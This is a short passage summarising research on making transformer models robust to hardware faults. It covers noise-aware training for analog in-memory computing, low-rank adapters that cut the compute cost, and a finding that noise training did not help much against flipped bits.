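Training did slightly better but took billions of tokens. *Efficient Transformer Adaptation for Analog In-Memory Computing Using Low-Rank Adapters* proposes a version that takes less compute by leaving the analog weights fixed and training only small adapters beside them.

Emonds and colleagues found that training with noise did not substantially improve robustness to flipped bits. They suspect that flips in the exponent change the numbers too much for training to compensate.
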